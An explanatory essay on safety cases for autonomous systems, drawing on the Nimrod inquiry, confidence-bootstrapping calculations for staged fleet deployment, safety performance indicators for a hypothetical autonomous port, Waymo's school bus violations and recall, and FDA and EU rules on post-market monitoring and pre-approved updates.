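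Some AI researchers reject safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that in a proper safety case, developers collect evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the complaint that people write safety cases only at the end, but they don't show that writing one throughout development improves people's reasoning.

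Their demand for hazard analysis and explicit reasoning is convincing, because a reviewer can't judge a claim without them. The demand for evidence from development is harder to meet, because frontier developers have little of the long experience that aerospace engineers have of which design decisions prevent accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that the usual method is difficult to apply when nobody knows where a model will be used. Habli helped write both the BIG argument and this critique, so their agreement is another case of support from two sources that aren't independent.

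### The Nimrod and "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed into a compartment with a very hot pipe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the Haddon-Cave review's finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. According to Haddon-Cave's summary of his report, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

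The work had obvious gaps. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. It didn't tell the ministry how many were unfinished. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

Thirty years of flying could not have justified the assumption. If there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet that has gone 30 years without a certain kind of accident a 30/35, or 86%, chance of avoiding it for another five. The chance of such an accident in those five years is therefore about 1 in 7. The two accident-free years at Port A are even weaker evidence, since the same formula gives a 1 in 3 chance that a truck will hit someone in the next year of the same operation.

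The Nimrod had also changed during those 30 years. Engineers added another hot duct around 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment around 1989, and the RAF used the aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore came from an earlier configuration that was used less heavily. The record also contained warnings. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s "did not ring alarm bells". He thinks people should also have taken warning when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in 2004. People who already believed the aircraft was safe could take each incident that didn't end in disaster as further proof.

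The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The equivalent mistake at Port B would be to write the argument at the manufacturer's head office and never show it to the crews who work between the lanes.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, and Hawkins cites this to support the view that safety cases are crucial. The conclusion is plausible for this one accident, because the hazard had already been listed and only needed proper assessment. But a simple hazard review might have worked just as well.

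Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would stop assuming the system was safe. He also wanted them to be short, with operators playing a major role in writing them. The Ministry of Defence rejected the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, counts the creation of the Military Aviation Authority among the most significant results of his review. But the authority still complains of safety cases that lack a connecting argument, so the reforms didn't solve the problem completely.

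### Confirmation bias and confidence scores

Leveson suspects that safety cases suffer from confirmation bias because their writers start from the conclusion they want, and the Nimrod safety case supports this suspicion. Diagrams can make the bias worse. Haddon-Cave has seen some that were yards long and warns that complexity gives false comfort. Although Bloomfield and Rushby have worked on safety cases for decades, they too call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance.

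Researchers have proposed several ways to combine the confidence in each part of a safety argument into one score for the whole. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) objects that such scores need reliable confidence values for the parts, which are themselves uncertain and subjective. The final score is also almost impossible to check against experience. Suppose a company gives each of 20 safety claims a score of 95% and later learns which are true. If the scores were right, about one claim should be false. But if each claim really had only an 85% chance of being true, there would still be an 18% chance of finding at most one false claim. Most companies will never have 20 comparable claims, let alone learn whether each one is true.

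Assessors can still use scores to find the weakest part within one argument. Another option is to explain the confidence in words. The 2023 paper describes a method in which authors write a confidence argument separate from the safety argument. They mark the points where a reader must trust the context, the evidence or the reasoning, and explain what doubts remain at each point and why these are small enough. The judgement still isn't objective, but a reviewer can dispute a reason more easily than a score of 0.95.

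The usual remedy for confirmation bias is independent challenge. Malcolm Jones describes three separate groups within an organisation: one makes the safety case, another looks for flaws and missing evidence, and the last examines the work of both before deciding. But QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case shows that a formally independent reviewer may add nothing. The port could test its reviewers by planting ten errors in a copy of the argument, such as a braking distance from the wrong truck. If the reviewers found only six, they probably missed a good share of the real errors too.

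Reviewers can also look for counter-evidence. The manufacturer could pay a team for every situation it finds at Port B in which the detector misses a dummy. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases, in which somebody argues for the opposite claim. A counter-case for Port B would collect the best evidence that the trucks will hit someone within ten years. Whoever wrote it would probably start with the salt spray, since that is the quickest way to reach that conclusion. If the people making the safety argument write all the defeaters themselves, they may choose ones they can easily refute.

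Some disagreements will remain when the port has to decide. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that dissenting cases can help people understand them. Suppose a night-crew foreman thinks his colleagues will cut across the truck lanes when it rains, but the manufacturer thinks the warning signs will stop them. The safety argument should include the foreman's view, his reasons and an observation that would settle the disagreement, such as a count of people in the lanes on the next five wet nights. To start before the count is done, the port's director should have to sign beside the foreman's objection and explain why the count can wait.

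## How should the argument change once the system is in service?

Port B could start with two trucks instead of twenty. A dangerous fault can then hurt fewer people before somebody notices it, and each month without an accident gives the port more reason to add trucks. Developers of autonomous vehicles commonly expand this way. It is hard to decide how many more trucks a clean record justifies, and for how long.

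### From a small fleet to a large one

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this process "confidence bootstrapping" and work out the mathematics. They calculate the probability that the fleet will complete a stated amount of further operation without causing an accident, rather than trying to show that the accident rate is extremely low, which for a car would take hundreds of millions of miles. If that probability is high enough, the fleet can go ahead, and the new operation becomes evidence for the next decision.

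Let P be the assessor's confidence, before the pilot, that the system has no dangerous faults. The pilot then passes without an accident, and the port wants to operate for k times as long again. If a faulty system would have had a chance h of completing the pilot without an accident, the probability of no accident in the further period is

[P + (1 − P)hᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)h]

Nobody knows h, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer. With P at 0.9 and k at 5, that value is about 0.69 and the answer is 94%. A fault with this h has a 69% chance of staying hidden during the pilot and an 84% chance of causing an accident in the longer period that follows. This is the worst value because a fault that causes accidents more often would probably have shown up already, and one that causes them less often would probably stay hidden for longer.

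Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further operation a clean pilot supports at 95% confidence.

| Confidence before the pilot that there are no dangerous faults | Further operation, compared with the pilot |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | One fifth as much |
| 0.82 | The same amount |
| 0.92 | 5 times as much |
| 0.95 | 100 times as much |

Suppose two trucks work at Port B for six months, or 12 truck-months, without an accident. An assessor who started with 0.92 confidence can be 95% confident about the next 60 truck-months, which is 30 months for two trucks but three months for twenty. An assessor who started with 0.50 confidence could approve twenty trucks for less than four days. The assessor in the last row of the table was already 95% confident before the pilot began, so that result is less impressive than it looks.

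A growing fleet uses up the approved amount of operation quickly. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles work in a restricted environment for two years. If the fleet then stays at five, the 95% confidence extends ten years ahead. If ten vehicles join every month, it extends only ten months. If three join every month for the first year and ten every month after that, it never falls below 15.4 months.

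The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, so Port B can learn little about snow from a pilot that runs from May to October. It also requires a realistic chance that the system has no dangerous faults, which is plausible for the truck's scanner but not for its detector. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues start from confidence that accidents are very rare, and use the same table as an approximation for early tests. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million km, and will accept 90% confidence of no accident at each step. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. Those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. But the 90% applies to each step separately. Before the first car sets out, the chance of an accident at some point in the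 expansion could be close to 20%.

A single accident reduces the calculated confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 km would be alarming in a car that should have fewer than one per 100 million km. Later, this drop makes the method unusable, since even a safe fleet eventually has accidents. Frequent updates also make the method harder to apply, because the earlier driving record counts only if the developer can show that each update left the car at least as safe.

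Independent protection can support early operation better than a longer pilot. Strigini (2025) describes an assessor who is 90% confident that a system has an accident on 1 in 10 million missions, but thinks the rate could otherwise be 1 in 100. Averaged over both possibilities, the accident rate is about 1 in 1,000. Strigini suggests looking for a backup claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If other evidence limits the worst case to 1 in 10,000, the average drops to about 1 in 100,000 before the system has operated at all.

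### Who takes the early risk?

A port that accepts 95% confidence accepts up to a 5% chance that a truck will hit a dock worker. Drug companies also test new products on a few people first, but those patients volunteer and can leave, whereas a pedestrian can't opt out of a trial on a public road.

A defender of staged deployment can reply that delay also leads to deaths if the new system is safer than human drivers, and that a small pilot is the least dangerous way to find out whether it is. That is a good reason to run a pilot somewhere, but it doesn't justify any particular distribution of the risk. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) proposes treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, instead of a single risk figure to minimise. One constraint could be that no group ends up in more danger than before, however many injuries the system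 prevents elsewhere.

Port B could answer part of the objection by running its first trucks at walking pace with attendants and letting any dock worker stop them. This would give the people who bear the risk some control over it.

### Indicators, thresholds and responses

A fleet with no accidents may still be operating under conditions that the safety argument never covered, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. The number of containers moved per hour is a useful measurement for a port, but it isn't a safety performance indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

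Two of the claims in the Port B argument might have these indicators.

| | People in the truck lanes | Misses by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 10 people a day walk in front of a truck | The detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 |
| Indicator | Daily count from security cameras, averaged over a week | Times the scanner stops a truck for someone the detector didn't report |
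| Threshold | More than 10, and a second threshold at 25 | Two in twelve months |
| Response | Above 10, find the cause and redo the calculation; above 25, run at walking pace until the lanes have a fence | Bring back the attendants and stage tests of similar situations |

The second threshold for people comes from the earlier calculation. At 10 people a day, a truck would hit someone about once in 274 years if the scanner and detector failed independently. At about 27 people a day, the rate rises to once in 100 years, and the top claim fails.

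The detector's threshold of two misses in a year has to separate bad luck from a real problem. A detector that only just met its claim would miss somebody about every 1,000 days, so it would have a 5% chance of reaching the threshold in a year. One that was ten times worse would have an 88% chance. Waiting for an injury would take far longer, since even with the worse detector a truck would hit someone only about once in 27 years.

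A claim can be false even when its indicator looks fine. If salt spray blinds the camera and the scanner together, the scanner doesn't stop the truck and nobody counts the miss. The port therefore needs a second check, such as reviewing security footage from days with heavy spray. It also needs detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that store the software version and operating conditions with each decision, so that an analyst can tell which version was at fault.

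The port and the manufacturer should agree on each response before the trucks start work, because a manager with a ship waiting may easily dismiss two misses as bad luck.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's crash record was already very good when its cars began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (filed with NHTSA, 2025), the cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon.

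The cause was a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and so move the car. Testing the predictions or the feature alone could easily have missed the fault.

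Several groups found parts of the problem. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car had passed close to children getting off the bus. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

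Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by 20 November, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo finished installing it on 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when pupils travel, and objected to the company "endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix".

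Waymo announced a recall in early December but refused to suspend service, saying that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes a case from 12 January. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers make this mistake too. But a school district police officer told The Texas Tribune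 (2026) that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend. His department issued Waymo 25 tickets between August and March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

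The update may still have had an effect, despite NHTSA's count. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, but the period after the fix was much longer, and Waymo was expanding into more cities. In Austin, the total rose from 19 violations in November to 25 tickets in March. If the two counts are comparable, violations became less frequent but didn't stop.

Three claims were in trouble, and the evidence against each is different.

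| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A car stays stopped until the school bus turns off its signals | 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta by late 2025 |
| The November update solved the problem | Most incidents in NHTSA's count came later, though the agency has not reached a conclusion |
| When the software asks for help, a remote worker gives the right answer | The wrong answer on 12 January |

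None of the school bus incidents was a crash, so they did not defeat the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a crash rate could not have revealed them. A useful indicator would have been the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally, with a very low threshold and a response ready for the first few cases.

Waymo could also have used that indicator for a quick early check on whether the update worked. At 1.5 violations a week, if the update had changed nothing, there would have been only a 5% chance of two school weeks without a violation in Austin. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school bus routes at the relevant hours, installed the update, and then returned a few cars under close observation. Two weeks without a violation would have been weaker evidence with a smaller fleet, so that trial would have needed to run longer.

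Waymo has restricted its service because of other faults. After finding that its software might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, as NHTSA recorded in April 2026. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. Both responses limited operation to conditions the company could still defend, as Austin had asked.

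### Updates approved in advance

If a manufacturer had to seek new approval for every retrained model, it might leave a known fault in service for months. In December 2022, the US Congress gave medical device manufacturers a way to avoid this delay, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to the FDA. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new submission.

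The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change could affect another.

For example, the plan for the software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain the software every six months on scans from new machines, provided each version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a test set. If a version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the software to find tumours as well, it needs a new submission, because the plan can't cover a new intended use.

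The pass mark should stay fixed, or small losses between versions could add up, as in a chain of medical device predicates. By law, another company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version before any changes under the plan, which limits one form of this drift.

Repeated testing can also let a poor version pass. Suppose the test set contains 300 bleeds, and a new version finds only 93% of bleeds in the long run. It has about a 10% chance of finding at least 285 and passing. If the developers try five equally poor versions, the chance that at least one passes could reach about 40%. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans for the final test.

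A deeper weakness is that the tests are chosen before anyone knows how a future update will fail. Waymo's August release would have passed any list of tests that left out stopped school buses. A plan therefore works best when the manufacturer installs an update at a few hospitals first, monitors it there, and can quickly restore the old version.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them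 and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents.

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI safety components in products such as machines and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On either timetable, the duties for safety components don't yet apply in December 2026. A provider of AI for uses such as recruitment needs to check the current text of the Act to see whether its duties have started.

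Separate EU rules have placed similar duties on medical device makers since May 2021. Makers must monitor their devices after sale. They must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, so the deadline never starts for a missed bleed that nobody notices.
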